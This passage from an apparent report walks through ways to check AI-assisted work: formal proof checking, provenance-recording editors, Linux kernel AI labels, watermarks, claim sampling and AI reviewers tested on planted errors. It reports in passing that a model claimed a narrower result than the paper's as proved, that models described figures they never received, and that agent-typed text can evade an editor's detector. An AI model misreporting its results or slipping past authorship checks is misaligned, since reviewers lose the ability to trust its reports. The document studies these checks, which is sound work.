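The method needs a claim that people can state exactly, definitions they already trust, and rules for deciding whether the claim follows. Much of theoretical statistics meets these conditions. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that translates the proofs in statistics papers into Lean step by step, following each paper's own argument. The system gives each result one of four verdicts: verified, verified if certain named assumptions hold, problem found, or unfinished. Wang ran it on the pre-correction versions of three published papers that were later publicly corrected, and in each it found the known error at the step the correction names. The same model, using Lean without KAPPA's procedure, sometimes reported a narrower result than the paper's as proved.

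Formal proof can settle less in the natural sciences. A computer can check that a prediction follows from a model of a cell, but only experiments can show whether cells behave like the model.

Most prose is even harder to check by computer. For a sentence such as "the buses can cope with our winters", someone would first have to decide how cold a winter and how long a route the claim covers, and how many breakdowns it allows. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve such ambiguities correctly in every mathematical text, and ordinary prose is usually less precise than mathematics.

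The analyst could still use the method for parts of a memo. She could state her cost comparison as a conditional claim: if battery prices fall by at least a certain percentage each year, and the lease lasts eight years at a certain price, then leasing costs less than buying. A computer could check all the arithmetic. The manager would also see immediately that the comparison assumes an eight-year lease, because the claim has to list its assumptions. He would still need evidence that battery prices will fall that fast.

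## Keeping a record of how the work was made

The manager depends on the analyst's account of where the memo's eight-year lease came from, just as readers of the Riemann proof depend on Levent Alpöge's account of who had the ideas. She may remember if he asks the next morning. She will probably still have an answer when a board member asks two months later, but it could easily be wrong.

### What people remember a week later

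Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of solutions to eight problems, such as ocean plastic waste. Participants noted five ideas per problem in a few keywords each, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences and worked alone on the rest, so everyone tried all four combinations. Nobody told them that a memory test would follow.

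About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 that were not theirs. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
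|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People did worst when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence themselves. They usually claimed the idea as their own, so they scored below chance. The analyst would be in this situation if she asked a model for typical lease terms and then typed the sentence about eight years herself.

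Among the sentences that participants had written alone, about half the ideas came from the chatbot. Participants were right only about 60% of the time when they claimed an idea in these sentences as their own, compared with about 83% when they credited AI. So an author who credits an idea to a model is more believable than one who claims it.

Asking the analyst how sure she is won't help much. Participants' average confidence about the source of an idea was 85 out of 100 when they had done everything themselves, and 80 when the chatbot supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence. In the second case, the more confident answers were slightly less accurate.

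Relying on writing style may be another cause, besides forgetting. Participants saw the sentences but not the keywords during the test, and 58% mentioned writing style as a clue. Someone who recognises her own style and assumes the idea was also hers will be wrong if it came from the chatbot. In a separate analysis, Zindulka and colleagues estimate that people remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised and guessed the rest, and a manager can't tell those guesses from memories.

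The experiment used 40 small ideas on subjects the participants had no particular stake in. The analyst will surely remember that she was the one who knew about the untrained mechanics, but the lease term is more like the experiment's ideas, a small detail among dozens that she had no reason to remember.

How much people feel like the author is also a poor guide to their contribution, because that feeling can grow even as the model writes more of the text. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email alone, and a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions. The texts written with AI felt less like their own, by about one point on a 7-point scale. When the suggestions imitated a participant's own style, the feeling of ownership recovered by 0.43 points, while the AI's share of the text rose by about five percentage points.

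The editor in that study shows each suggestion in grey and turns it black when the writer accepts it. At that moment, the writer knows where the words came from and the program has the data to identify their source, but the page no longer shows it. A provenance record preserves this information as evidence, collected during the work, of who or what produced each part and at whose request.

### Recording the writing of a document

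*HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an online editor that records how a text is written. Whoever assigns the task can set the rules, including a time limit, whether the writer may paste text, and how much she may use the built-in AI assistant. The editor logs what she types, deletes, copies and pastes, what she asks the assistant, what she inserts from its answers, and when she leaves the editor or returns.

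At the end, Humanly issues a certificate that a reviewer can open through a link. It contains the log, the rules that applied, a replay of the document being written, and figures on how much of the text the writer typed, pasted or took from the assistant. Humanly also adds a digital signature made with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the signed parts have been changed.

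If the analyst had written the bus memo in Humanly, her manager could go to page 9 in the replay. He might see that she asked the assistant for a cost comparison, that the answer mentioned an eight-year lease, and that she inserted the answer unchanged.

Humanly's developers surveyed three groups of 30 people, who set a task, wrote a text or examined a certificate. Those who examined certificates were the most positive, rating the system's fairness and trustworthiness at 4.36 out of 5. Writers gave it 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety, and some were uneasy about being recorded in such detail. The survey did not test whether people who see a certificate can tell an honest writer from a dishonest one.

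One way to cheat is to have an agent type in the editor. Humanly tries to detect this using the rhythm of the keystrokes and the pattern of edits. It flagged 17 of 20 sessions in which OpenAI's Codex did the work, and none of the 17 sessions by people. With only 17 human sessions, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 16%. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer by hand from her phone will also pass, because a person is doing the typing.

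Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also compared Humanly with seven other products, using their public documentation. All seven offer a replay and figures on authorship. Grammarly Authorship separates typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in the writing programs it supports. Turnitin Clarity lets teachers set assignments with rules on AI use and sends them a report on how each student wrote. The other five work mainly through Google Docs or browser extensions, and their documentation doesn't mention a log of AI assistance. Only Humanly signs its certificates, but its developers chose which features to compare.

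A product can have information about how a text was written and still fail to use it. In June 2026, Humanly's developers had GPTZero's writing assistant generate text in Google Docs, then ran GPTZero's AI scan on it. The scan rated the text as human because it analyzed only the finished text and didn't account for the assistant having just generated it.

### Tying each change to a request

A replay shows when a sentence appeared, but a coauthor who finds a strange sentence mostly wants to know why it is there. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) presents Reactant, a free tool that saves each request to an AI agent and the resulting change. The writer puts a short instruction in the document next to the passage it concerns, like a comment for a colleague. An agent such as Claude Code or Codex then carries out the instructions one at a time.

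For each instruction, Reactant saves the exact wording, the model, and the document before and after. The agent must also hand in a list of its edits, marking each as an addition, a deletion or a transformation of earlier words. In simplified form, the record behind the eight-year lease might look like this:

```
{
  "request": "<@edit: make this more specific>",
  "agent": "Claude Code, Opus 5",
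  "before": "Leasing costs less than buying.",
  "after": "Leasing costs less than buying over eight years.",
  "edit_correspondences": [
    {"kind": "added",
     "before": null,
     "after": {"range": [30, 47], "text": " over eight years"}}
  ]
}
```

The range gives the position of the new words, counted in characters. The manager can see from this record in a few seconds that the analyst asked for a more specific sentence and the model supplied the number.

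The list of edits is necessary because two versions of a document don't always show what happened between them. Correcting a word can leave the same text as deleting it and writing a new one. Reactant checks that the listed edits turn the old version into the new one, and rejects the list if they don't. It can't check whether the agent described a transformation correctly or understood the request.

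Xiao used Reactant to write the paper about it and traced one passage of the introduction, which argues that authors should be able to keep their usual editor. Xiao first asked for a paragraph on three advantages of the tool, including this one. In three later requests, Xiao added a source, replaced it with the original paper, and asked for a sentence on how the argument agrees with earlier findings. Xiao presents this as ordinary revision, and it is, but a reviewer would also learn that the claim came before the source, and might read that source with more care.

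The record has large gaps. When Xiao examined the introduction's history, it contained 62 saved states. One was the starting text, 38 came from requests to an agent, and 23 contained changes made outside Reactant, which the tool labels as unexplained. A person may have typed these changes or pasted them from another chatbot.

Three of Xiao's colleagues have used Reactant for more than four months, each making at least 100 requests. One of them traced a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student to an instruction so vague that the agent had also changed another file. The same researcher could later tell text that AI had only proofread from text it had generated. These are reports from experienced academics who know the developer, and Xiao did not compare Reactant with other ways of working.

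### Labels on code

Programmers have kept records of their changes for decades. Most use Git, which stores each change as a commit with an author, a date and a message. Git can show which commit last changed any line. But the commit usually has the name of the person who submitted the code, even if an agent wrote all of it.

The simplest remedy is a label in the commit message. The Linux kernel's developers introduced one and dropped it within the year.

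| Rule | What contributors had to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The AI tool, its version and any code-analysis tools | `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse` |
| From July 2026 | That a language model helped, and any code-analysis tools | `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse` |
| From October 2026 | No label | None |

The original rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* was meant to help track AI's role in the project. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed the July change, arguing that model names gave companies free advertising and added "little or no useful information".

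In the discussion that followed, several developers wanted to know what the model had done. One suggested adding a comment to the label, such as "translate commit message" or "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Another had taught his agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` (Carvalho Chehab, 2026). Either form would help a reviewer more than a model's name, because a translated message and a generated design need different checks. Brauner preferred to drop the general rule and let each part of the project decide.

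Nobody had a way to enforce the label. A developer quoted in a reply by Stoakes (2026) pointed out that contributors who leave it out can deny having used AI. Some maintainers, the people who accept changes into the project, didn't want the label. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, mentioned in the discussion of Brauner's proposal that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting code. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, asked to keep them because he already found them useful for many changes in his areas.

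The opponents won. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported in October that the maintainers had decided to drop the requirement, and the current documentation no longer mentions the label. According to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), the maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made their code, but in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes. Separate Linux kernel guidelines for tool-generated content suggest that contributors give the prompts if there were only a few, or summarize a longer session, and state which parts of the code the tool affected.

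A cover letter reaches the reviewer at the right time, but it doesn't become part of the commit, so a programmer who finds a fault years later may never see it. LPAR, a personal blog that opposes the change, argues that it will then be hard to find out whether a model introduced the fault. It adds that the US Copyright Office expects applicants to separate what people wrote from what AI generated, which is difficult without a record.

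The "Signed-off-by" line in Linux commit messages has survived all these changes. Contributors must add it with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The documentation forbids AI agents to add this line and makes the person who signs responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code. The project has dropped a label that nobody could verify, but it still has a particular person answerable for each change. That seems reasonable for a maintainer who has to decide whether to accept a change, though the line doesn't show which parts the person thought about.

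Other tools save the session itself. Xiao notes that Claude Code stores a copy of the files with each prompt, so a programmer can see what resulted from each prompt. But one prompt often contains several requests, and the copies don't show which request caused which change.

Line-level attribution is more precise. Agent Trace, an open format that the makers of the coding tool Cursor proposed in early 2026, labels ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can link each range to the conversation behind it. For Smith's refund tool, such a record could have led the data team from the faulty format to the session in which Claude made it up. It would not have warned anyone beforehand, because the faulty lines would have had the same label as Claude's correct code.

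### Marks that travel with the file

All these records stay in the editor or the project folder, so when the analyst emails her memo as a PDF, the board gets the text without its history. Two techniques attach information to the work itself.

Content credentials are a signed description stored inside a file. They can list the program that created the file, later edits and whether AI was involved, along with a digital fingerprint of the contents. If somebody changes the contents without updating the credentials, the fingerprint no longer matches. Content credentials suit photographs and videos, which people usually share as whole files. They work less well for a memo, because copying its text into an email doesn't copy the credentials.

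A watermark is a statistical pattern in the words, so it survives copying. In a well-known design, the model uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide its vocabulary into a green and a red part before it writes each word. It then slightly favours green words. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can repeat the division and count. If a text has *T* words, *G* of them are green, and γ is the share expected by chance, the test statistic is

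z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ = ½, a 200-word paragraph of ordinary text should contain about 100 green words. If a paragraph of that length contains 130, *z* is 4.2, which ordinary text would reach less than once in 50,000 times. If the analyst then rewrites half of the paragraph in her own words, the count falls to about 115 and *z* to 2.1, which ordinary text reaches about once in 60 times. A manager who tested every paragraph of a long report with 2.1 as the threshold would expect a few false alarms.

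Zhu, Zhang and colleagues point out that watermarks work only if the model adds them. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

At best, both techniques show that a machine was involved. The memo would have the same watermark if the analyst had dictated every point, including the eight years, and had the model turn her notes into sentences. If an author has already disclosed her use of AI, a watermark only confirms what the manager knew.

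### What a record can prove

If the manager has a complete Humanly log of the memo, what he can learn about the eight-year lease depends on what the analyst did.

| What really happened | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The assistant suggested eight years, and she thought it over and agreed | AI text, unchanged |
| The assistant suggested eight years, and she never read the page | AI text, unchanged |
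| She chose eight years and told the assistant to use it | AI text, after a request for eight years |
| She chose eight years and typed the sentence | Typed text |
| She copied the sentence by hand from a chatbot on her phone | Typed text |

Like a plain transcript, the log can't distinguish a considered decision from an oversight. It also can't distinguish a sentence the writer composed from one she copied by hand. Humanly records that a writer has left the editor but not where she went, and people leave for many innocent reasons. Its developers say that a certificate is not a verdict on authorship. There is also a proof that a transcript can't settle authorship in general.

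The percentage of text a person typed is the least useful part of the record. An analyst who types out a chatbot's answer scores higher than one who dictates careful instructions to an assistant. The manager learns more from places where the analyst asked for something specific, or rejected or corrected a suggestion. A request for "an eight-year lease, as the finance office suggested" is good evidence that the analyst made a decision, although she could in theory have got that request from another model.

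When the analyst accepts a detail that matters, she can fill the most important gap by writing one line in the log or in a comment, such as "Eight years was the model's suggestion. I kept it because two manufacturers offer that term." She would have to write it at the time, since a week later she might be guessing. The note is only her word, but the manager can check the reason she gives with the manufacturers.

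### The burden on the reviewer and the author

Software can record a session with almost no effort from the author, but somebody has to read the result. Reactant saved 62 states for the introduction of one paper. A manager who has one afternoon for a 12-page memo won't read several hundred saved states. A complete log therefore doesn't make the memo auditable in Rasheed and colleagues' sense.

The log becomes useful when the manager can look up a specific claim in it. In Reactant, a reader can select a phrase and see only the requests that shaped it. If the manager doubts five of the 60 claims, he can check the requests behind those five without reading the rest of the log.

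He could also ask a model to read the log for him. One of Xiao's colleagues usually asks an agent why a sentence reads as it does, then opens the saved history to confirm the answer. Confirming it is necessary because a model can misreport a log as easily as a source. The Linux guidelines allow a summary of a long session, but a summary written by the contributor's agent needs the same caution.

The main drawback for the author is the loss of privacy. A detailed log records her false starts, typing speed, breaks and everything she pasted. If the analyst gave the assistant a confidential offer from a manufacturer, the log contains that offer. People may also stop asking a model basic questions if they know their manager will read them.

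Zhu, Zhang and colleagues warn that recording can turn into routine surveillance and that institutions could treat certificates as a shortcut to punishment. In their view, writers should know in advance what the system records, who can see it and for how long, and whether a public link opens a summary or the full replay. They also want organisations to have rules for consent and appeals.

The analyst could sensibly save the full log but hand in only the specification, the memo and her notes on important decisions. If the manager had a question about a particular claim, she would show him only the part of the log that concerns it. This protects her drafts, but it also lets her choose what he sees, so he needs some assurance that the extract is genuine.

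### Who should hold the record

The analyst should sign the memo, because she will have to answer for it. But she shouldn't be the one to vouch for the log, because she has an interest in what it contains. A log that she keeps on her own computer and can edit is a more detailed version of her own account. That may be enough between colleagues who trust each other, but not for a court or for a university deciding whether a student cheated.

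Reactant keeps its history in the author's project folder. It stores each version under a fingerprint of its contents and has a command that reports inconsistencies, which helps detect accidental and careless changes. An author who controls the whole folder could still delete the history and build a new one. Git has the same weakness until the author shares her commits. Once colleagues have copies, she can't quietly replace the old version.

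Humanly deals with this by signing the certificate itself, so a reviewer has to trust, rather than the writer, the company or university that runs the system. But anyone can install Humanly on their own server and control the signing key. If the analyst ran the server, a valid signature would prove only that her own system had issued the certificate. The reviewer should first check whose key it is. The authority's IT department could run the server for a memo, and the university could run it for a student's essay.

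People who don't want to write in a special editor have a simpler option. At the end of each working day, the analyst computes a fingerprint of her saved transcript and emails it to her manager. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the contents, so she doesn't have to show him her drafts. If he later asks about the lease, she gives him that day's transcript, and he computes the fingerprint again. A match proves that she hasn't changed the transcript since she sent the email. It can't prove that she saved every conversation, or that the transcript was genuine to begin with.

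## Checking the claims: tracing, sampling and planted errors

A genuine transcript can show that the eight-year lease came from the model, but it can't show that leasing for eight years costs less than buying. Somebody has to check that claim against evidence, and checking all 60 claims in the memo would take the manager about five hours. If he has less time, he can check only some of them, share the work with a colleague or use an AI system. Each of these options leaves some errors undetected, and he can estimate roughly how many.

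### Tracing a claim to its evidence

The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into single claims. "Battery prices fell by 20% last year and will keep falling, so buying now means overpaying" contains a fact, a forecast and a conclusion, and a source may support only one of them.
2. Mark the claims that the recommendation depends on. For each claim, the manager imagines that it is false and asks whether the board should still lease.
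3. Find the passage that should support the claim. A link to a 90-page report is not enough.
4. Judge whether the passage supports the claim as strongly as the memo states it.
5. Look for contrary evidence, in the memo's own sources and in a short separate search.
6. Write down the passage, the verdict and the minutes it took.

The kind of evidence to look for depends on the claim. *ScientistOne* (2026), a paper on automated research, distinguishes four types of claim. A citation must trace back to its source, a number to a recorded result, and a description of a method to the code that implements it. A conclusion must follow from other claims that are themselves supported.

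Most of the memo's claims are citation claims, but "leasing costs less than buying over eight years" is the result of a calculation, so the manager needs to see that calculation rather than a link. "Buying now means overpaying" is a conclusion, and he has to check whether it follows. If the lease has a fixed price, the authority won't benefit from cheaper batteries for eight years, so page 9 undermines one of the analyst's two reasons for leasing. He could confirm every citation in the memo without noticing this.

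The research system in *ARIS* (2026) records its verdicts as "supported", "partially supported" or "invalidated" in a ledger next to the evidence. A reviewer with limited time also needs "could not check", because a claim with missing evidence may still be true. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) audited several research systems on a fixed budget. The audit could not verify 7.2% of the records from the paper's own system, XCientist, and 41.8% to 58.6% of those from the others. GPT-6 Astra then reassessed the 198 unresolved records with web access. It judged that 14.3% to 31.4% of them, depending on the system, had drifted from their evidence. People reviewed 20 selected records and kept the label on 14, so the reassessment is also uncertain.

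A careful reviewer can still go wrong at step 4. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a team of 30 AI agents that writes and checks research papers. One of the team's papers opened by stating that wrong labels in training data lower "the accuracy of linear classifiers", although the study had tested only logistic regression. The checking agent had matched a similar sentence to a true claim about logistic regression and accepted the broader wording.

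Nguyen and Bagci now have the system first list what a study did not test and then check the sentences. The manager can do the same. If a winter trial covered one model of bus at −5 °C, he writes down "other models" and "colder days" as untested. He will then notice that a sentence about "electric buses in winter" covers more than the trial did.

The times in step 6 help with planning the next review. In *AgentHop* (2026), people audited questions about scientific papers, taking a median of 88 seconds per question. Each question was already divided into claims, with the section where each claim should appear. If the analyst supplied the passage behind each claim and the manager spent 88 seconds on each, he could check all 60 in 88 minutes. That estimate is optimistic because the median excludes 187 reviews of more than five minutes, on the assumption that the person had stepped away, when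 some of those reviews may have been hard.

### Four measures of auditability

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures in what they call the Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard:

- Provenance coverage: PCov = claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims
- Provenance soundness: PSnd = citation pairs in which the source supports the claim ÷ all citation pairs
- Contradiction transparency: CTran = conflicts between sources that the report mentions ÷ all conflicts between its sources
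- Audit effort: AEff = minutes an expert spends verifying a sample of claims ÷ claims in the sample

A citation pair is one claim and one source cited for it. The standard rates each pair from 0 to 1 for how well the source supports the claim, and counts the pairs above a threshold that each field has to choose.

Suppose the manager traces five of the memo's claims.

| Claim | Source | Does the source support it? | Minutes |
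|---|---|---|---|
| Battery prices fell by 20% last year | Market report | Yes | 3 |
| Battery prices will keep falling until 2030 | Market report | No, only if demand holds | 8 in all |
| (same claim) | Bank forecast | Yes | |
| The buses keep 70% of their range in winter | City trial | Yes | 5 |
| Fast charging doesn't shorten battery life | Manufacturer's brochure | No, it doesn't cover battery life | 4 |
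| Leasing costs less than buying over eight years | None | | 10 |

The model also read a trial in which the buses kept only 55% of their range, and the memo leaves it out. The memo does mention that the market report and the bank forecast differ on how fast prices will fall. The scores are therefore:

- PCov = 4/5 = 0.8
- PSnd = 3/5 = 0.6
- CTran = 1/2 = 0.5
- AEff = 30/5 = 6 minutes per claim

The example also shows how the scores can be misleading. The analyst could raise coverage to 1 by attaching any source to the last claim, though soundness would then fall. Contradiction transparency counts only the sources that the model retrieved, so it would have been 1 if the model had never found the second winter trial. Step 5 includes a separate search for this reason. Rasheed and colleagues also suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path.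 The claim about the cost of leasing has no path to count, even though it took the manager the longest to check.

Rasheed and colleagues give a confusing example with three claims and a soundness of 0.25. In the figure caption, they explain the score as one valid citation pair out of four, which fits the definition. In the text, they explain it as one claim out of four having a complete path, but that would measure coverage, and the example has only three claims.

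Rasheed and colleagues propose the standard but report no experiments with it. *Agon* (2026) describes it as a diagnostic framework, and *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) lists it among related work. There seems to be no published test of whether reports with better scores contain fewer errors. Until there is one, the individual verdicts in the table are more useful to the manager than the four numbers.

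### What a random sample can show

Suppose the manager numbers the 60 claims, picks 20 at random and finds nothing wrong. If exactly one claim in the memo were false, the chance that it was among the 40 he didn't check would be 40/60. If *K* claims were false, the chance that he missed them all would be

40/60 × 39/59 × 38/58 × … (*K* factors)

This comes to 7.7% for six false claims and 4.8% for seven. He can therefore rule out seven or more at 95% confidence, but there could still be six.

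| Claims checked, all correct | Time at five minutes each | False claims there could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 minutes | 14 |
| 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 |
| 30 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 4 |
| 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2 |
| 60 | 5 hours | 0 |

The first 20 checks are therefore worth far more than the last 20. But if one of the first 20 claims checked is false, the best guess is three false claims in the whole memo, and there could be as many as 11. The manager might then reasonably send the memo back and ask the analyst to check it herself.

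These limits apply only if he chooses the claims at random. Checking the 20 claims on the first four pages could mislead him, because the analyst may have read those pages more carefully than the rest. The calculation also assumes that he recognises every false claim he checks.

### Spending time on the claims that matter most

Random sampling ignores how important each claim is, so the year another city bought its first electric bus is as likely to be checked as the price of a lease. In two hours, the manager can check 24 claims. If he chooses them at random, each claim has a 60% chance of going unchecked, including the one that would change the board's decision.

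Suppose the recommendation depends on 12 claims. He can check all of them in the first hour and use the second for 12 random claims from the other 48. If he finds no errors, up to nine of those 48 could still be false. With 24 random checks across the whole memo, the limit would be only five, but this way he checks every claim behind the recommendation.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) uses a similar approach to compare research reports. Its AI judge sends a claim for checking only when the claim could affect the verdict. A second model then opens the cited page, searches further if necessary, and reports what it could not settle. The method as a whole agreed with people's preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the selective checking.

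The random half is still necessary because the manager may be wrong about which claims matter. AI checkers have this problem too. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested twelve AI reviewers on them in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). One was their own system, Skepthical, which has a separate part for checking citations. When that part missed a miscitation, it was usually because it had never selected the claim for checking.

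### Estimating what two checkers missed

If the manager and a colleague both check the whole memo without talking to each other, they can estimate how many errors neither has found. Suppose he finds 12, she finds 10, and six are on both lists. She found half of his errors, so she probably finds about half of all errors, and her 10 would then be half of 20. In general, the estimate is

total errors ≈ (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

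Together they have found 16 different errors, so about four of the estimated 20 remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If they had both found five of the same errors, the estimated total would have been 24, and with seven it would have been 17.

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, so the colleague is no more likely to find an error the manager found than one the manager missed. In practice, some errors are easier for everybody to find than others. The two lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate comes out too low.

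Zubeldia and colleagues' results show how much this matters, because they knew how many errors they had planted. In the 15 astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 125 of the 177 errors, and Claude Code, with detailed instructions, found 108. The correlation between their results was 0.27, where 0 means that two systems find only as many of the same errors as chance predicts. That implies that both systems found about 87 of the same errors, and from that overlap the formula estimates a total of 155. Together they had found about 146, so a reviewer would have expected nine more errors when there were 31.

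The formula was much more accurate for miscitations, where the correlation was only about 0.04. The two systems found 21 and 12 of the 45 miscitations, with six in common, which gives an estimate of 42.

The formula assumes that the manager and his colleague find errors independently. If their findings had a correlation of 0.27, their counts of 12 and 10 errors, with six in common, would fit a total of about 29 errors rather than 20. It is therefore safer to treat the formula's answer as a minimum. He can make the assumption more realistic by choosing a colleague with different expertise, such as someone from the workshop.

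### How many errors AI systems find

An AI system can check a long document in minutes. To find out how many errors it misses, researchers plant some and count how many it reports. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing some statements and deleting others. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them for about 30 cents per paper. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93.

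Different models therefore make useful second checkers for each other. Running the same model three times did not find additional errors.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. A careful referee would ask whether the researchers had measured anything else, but none of the systems raised the question. A reviewer who has a list of what the document should contain, such as the acceptance tests in a specification, is more likely to notice a gap.

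Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments about other passages were right. At five minutes each, 51 comments on the memo would take the manager four and a quarter hours, not much less than checking all 60 claims himself.

Results on other benchmarks are similar for recent models and much worse for older ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors that invalidate a paper's main claims and counted a model as successful if the right passage was among its ten best guesses. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older downloadable models.

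| Benchmark | Papers | Best system | Planted errors it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 in eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 altered copies of papers in machine learning | GPT-5 | 39.1% |
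| Alharbi | 55 in machine learning | Pixtral-Large, told to verify | 25% |

The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-5.5 is no longer the strongest model, and newer ones may find more.

### Getting more out of an AI checker

Instructions make a large difference to how many errors an AI agent finds. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked Claude Code in one sentence to write a referee report on the astrophysics papers, it found 28.8% of the errors. With detailed instructions on what to check and how, the same agent with the same tools found 61.0%. It wrote and ran 21 programs to test the numbers and formulas, whereas with the short request it only read the paper and replied.

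A 471-word prompt that named four kinds of error, with a brief example of each, did nearly as well, at 53.1%. However, 16.7% of its flags on unaltered papers were clearly false, compared with 3.5% for the detailed instructions. In Alharbi's test, adding an instruction to cross-check the paper raised the two models' average from 12.1% to 22.2%. Both models still missed most of the errors, and half of their reviews of text-only papers described figures they had not received.

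Miscitations were the hardest errors to find in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical found 46.7% of them, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical's program always retrieves the cited papers, while Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where Claude Code found 60.0% of the miscitations and Skepthical 53.3%. This is probably because models have learned enough of that literature to recognise many false statements about it. They are unlikely to have learned nearly as much about a city's bus trials, so the manager should make the checker open each source and quote the passage it relied on.

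Zubeldia and colleagues also measured false alarms on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Models and automatic tests judged whether the flags were false, and no person checked the results.

People who use such tools often complain about false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview, an open-source review system, on a public website, where it made 27,587 comments on people's papers. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A model classified 39% of the disliked comments as false alarms and another 17% as trivial. Only 2.5% of all comments got any vote, so these figures don't show the overall rate of false alarms.

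### Why real errors may be harder to find

In the few studies that include both planted and real errors, AI checkers do worse on the real ones. Nguyen and Bagci planted errors in a finished paper by pointing five citations at the wrong source and exaggerating six claims. Their checking agents found all eleven errors in each of three runs, with no false alarms on the untouched citations and two on the untouched claims.

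Then two people audited five finished papers by hand. They found one wrong number among 618, but five sentences that claimed more than the study had tested. The original checking agent had caught three of the five. After Nguyen and Bagci added the rule about listing what a study did not test, the agent caught four, but they wrote that rule after seeing the answers. Five sentences are also too few to establish a catch rate.

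In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) compared planted errors with real ones on a larger scale. Their review system found more than 70% of the contradictions they had planted in the main claims of AI conference papers. In papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error, it found the stated error in 16% of cases, or 26% if a similar criticism counted as a match.

Some of this gap has other explanations. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, fields the system was not built for. Some authors also explained the withdrawal so vaguely that a correct criticism might not have counted. For the planted contradictions, the system had four attempts at each paper.

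Still, planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. Someone who plants an error usually changes only one passage, so the error contradicts something nearby. Human raters checked a sample of 50 of Teo and colleagues' contradictions and found that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences. Alharbi made sure that every manuscript still contained the evidence against its planted errors, which is a fair way to test whether a model reads carefully. But a real mistake can be consistent throughout a document. If the memo assumes an eight-year lease in every table, a reader can't tell from the memo alone that nobody chose that figure.

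Models also produce many of the planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues used one model to write their errors and another to filter them, and they warn that other models may notice these errors easily. When they checked 40 of the errors by hand, 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors.

Planted errors can also be too hard or unusual. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all the errors, so he made the next sets subtler. Nobody knows how often each kind of error occurs in real papers, so a score of 71% on planted errors can't be converted into the share of real errors a checker would find.

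The manager can use the same technique to test a checker before he relies on it. He plants ten errors, including a few omissions, in a copy of the memo and gives the copy to the AI system. Suppose the system finds eight of the planted errors and four real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the memo has five real errors, and the system has missed one. If the system is only half as likely to find a real error as a planted one, the memo has ten, and the system has missed six. A checker is clearly not good enough if it misses most of the planted errors, but it may still miss real errors even if it finds every planted one.

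## Judging from the finished text who wrote the words and who had the ideas

Suppose the analyst has left the transport authority, and nobody can find a specification or a transcript. The manager can still check the memo's claims, but he has to work out whose idea the eight-year lease was from the 12 pages alone. He can read them and guess, or he can use a detector, a program or prompted model that judges from a finished text whether a person or a model produced it. The best detectors are now very good at recognising a model's words, but they are less reliable at identifying who had the ideas.

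### What readers can tell

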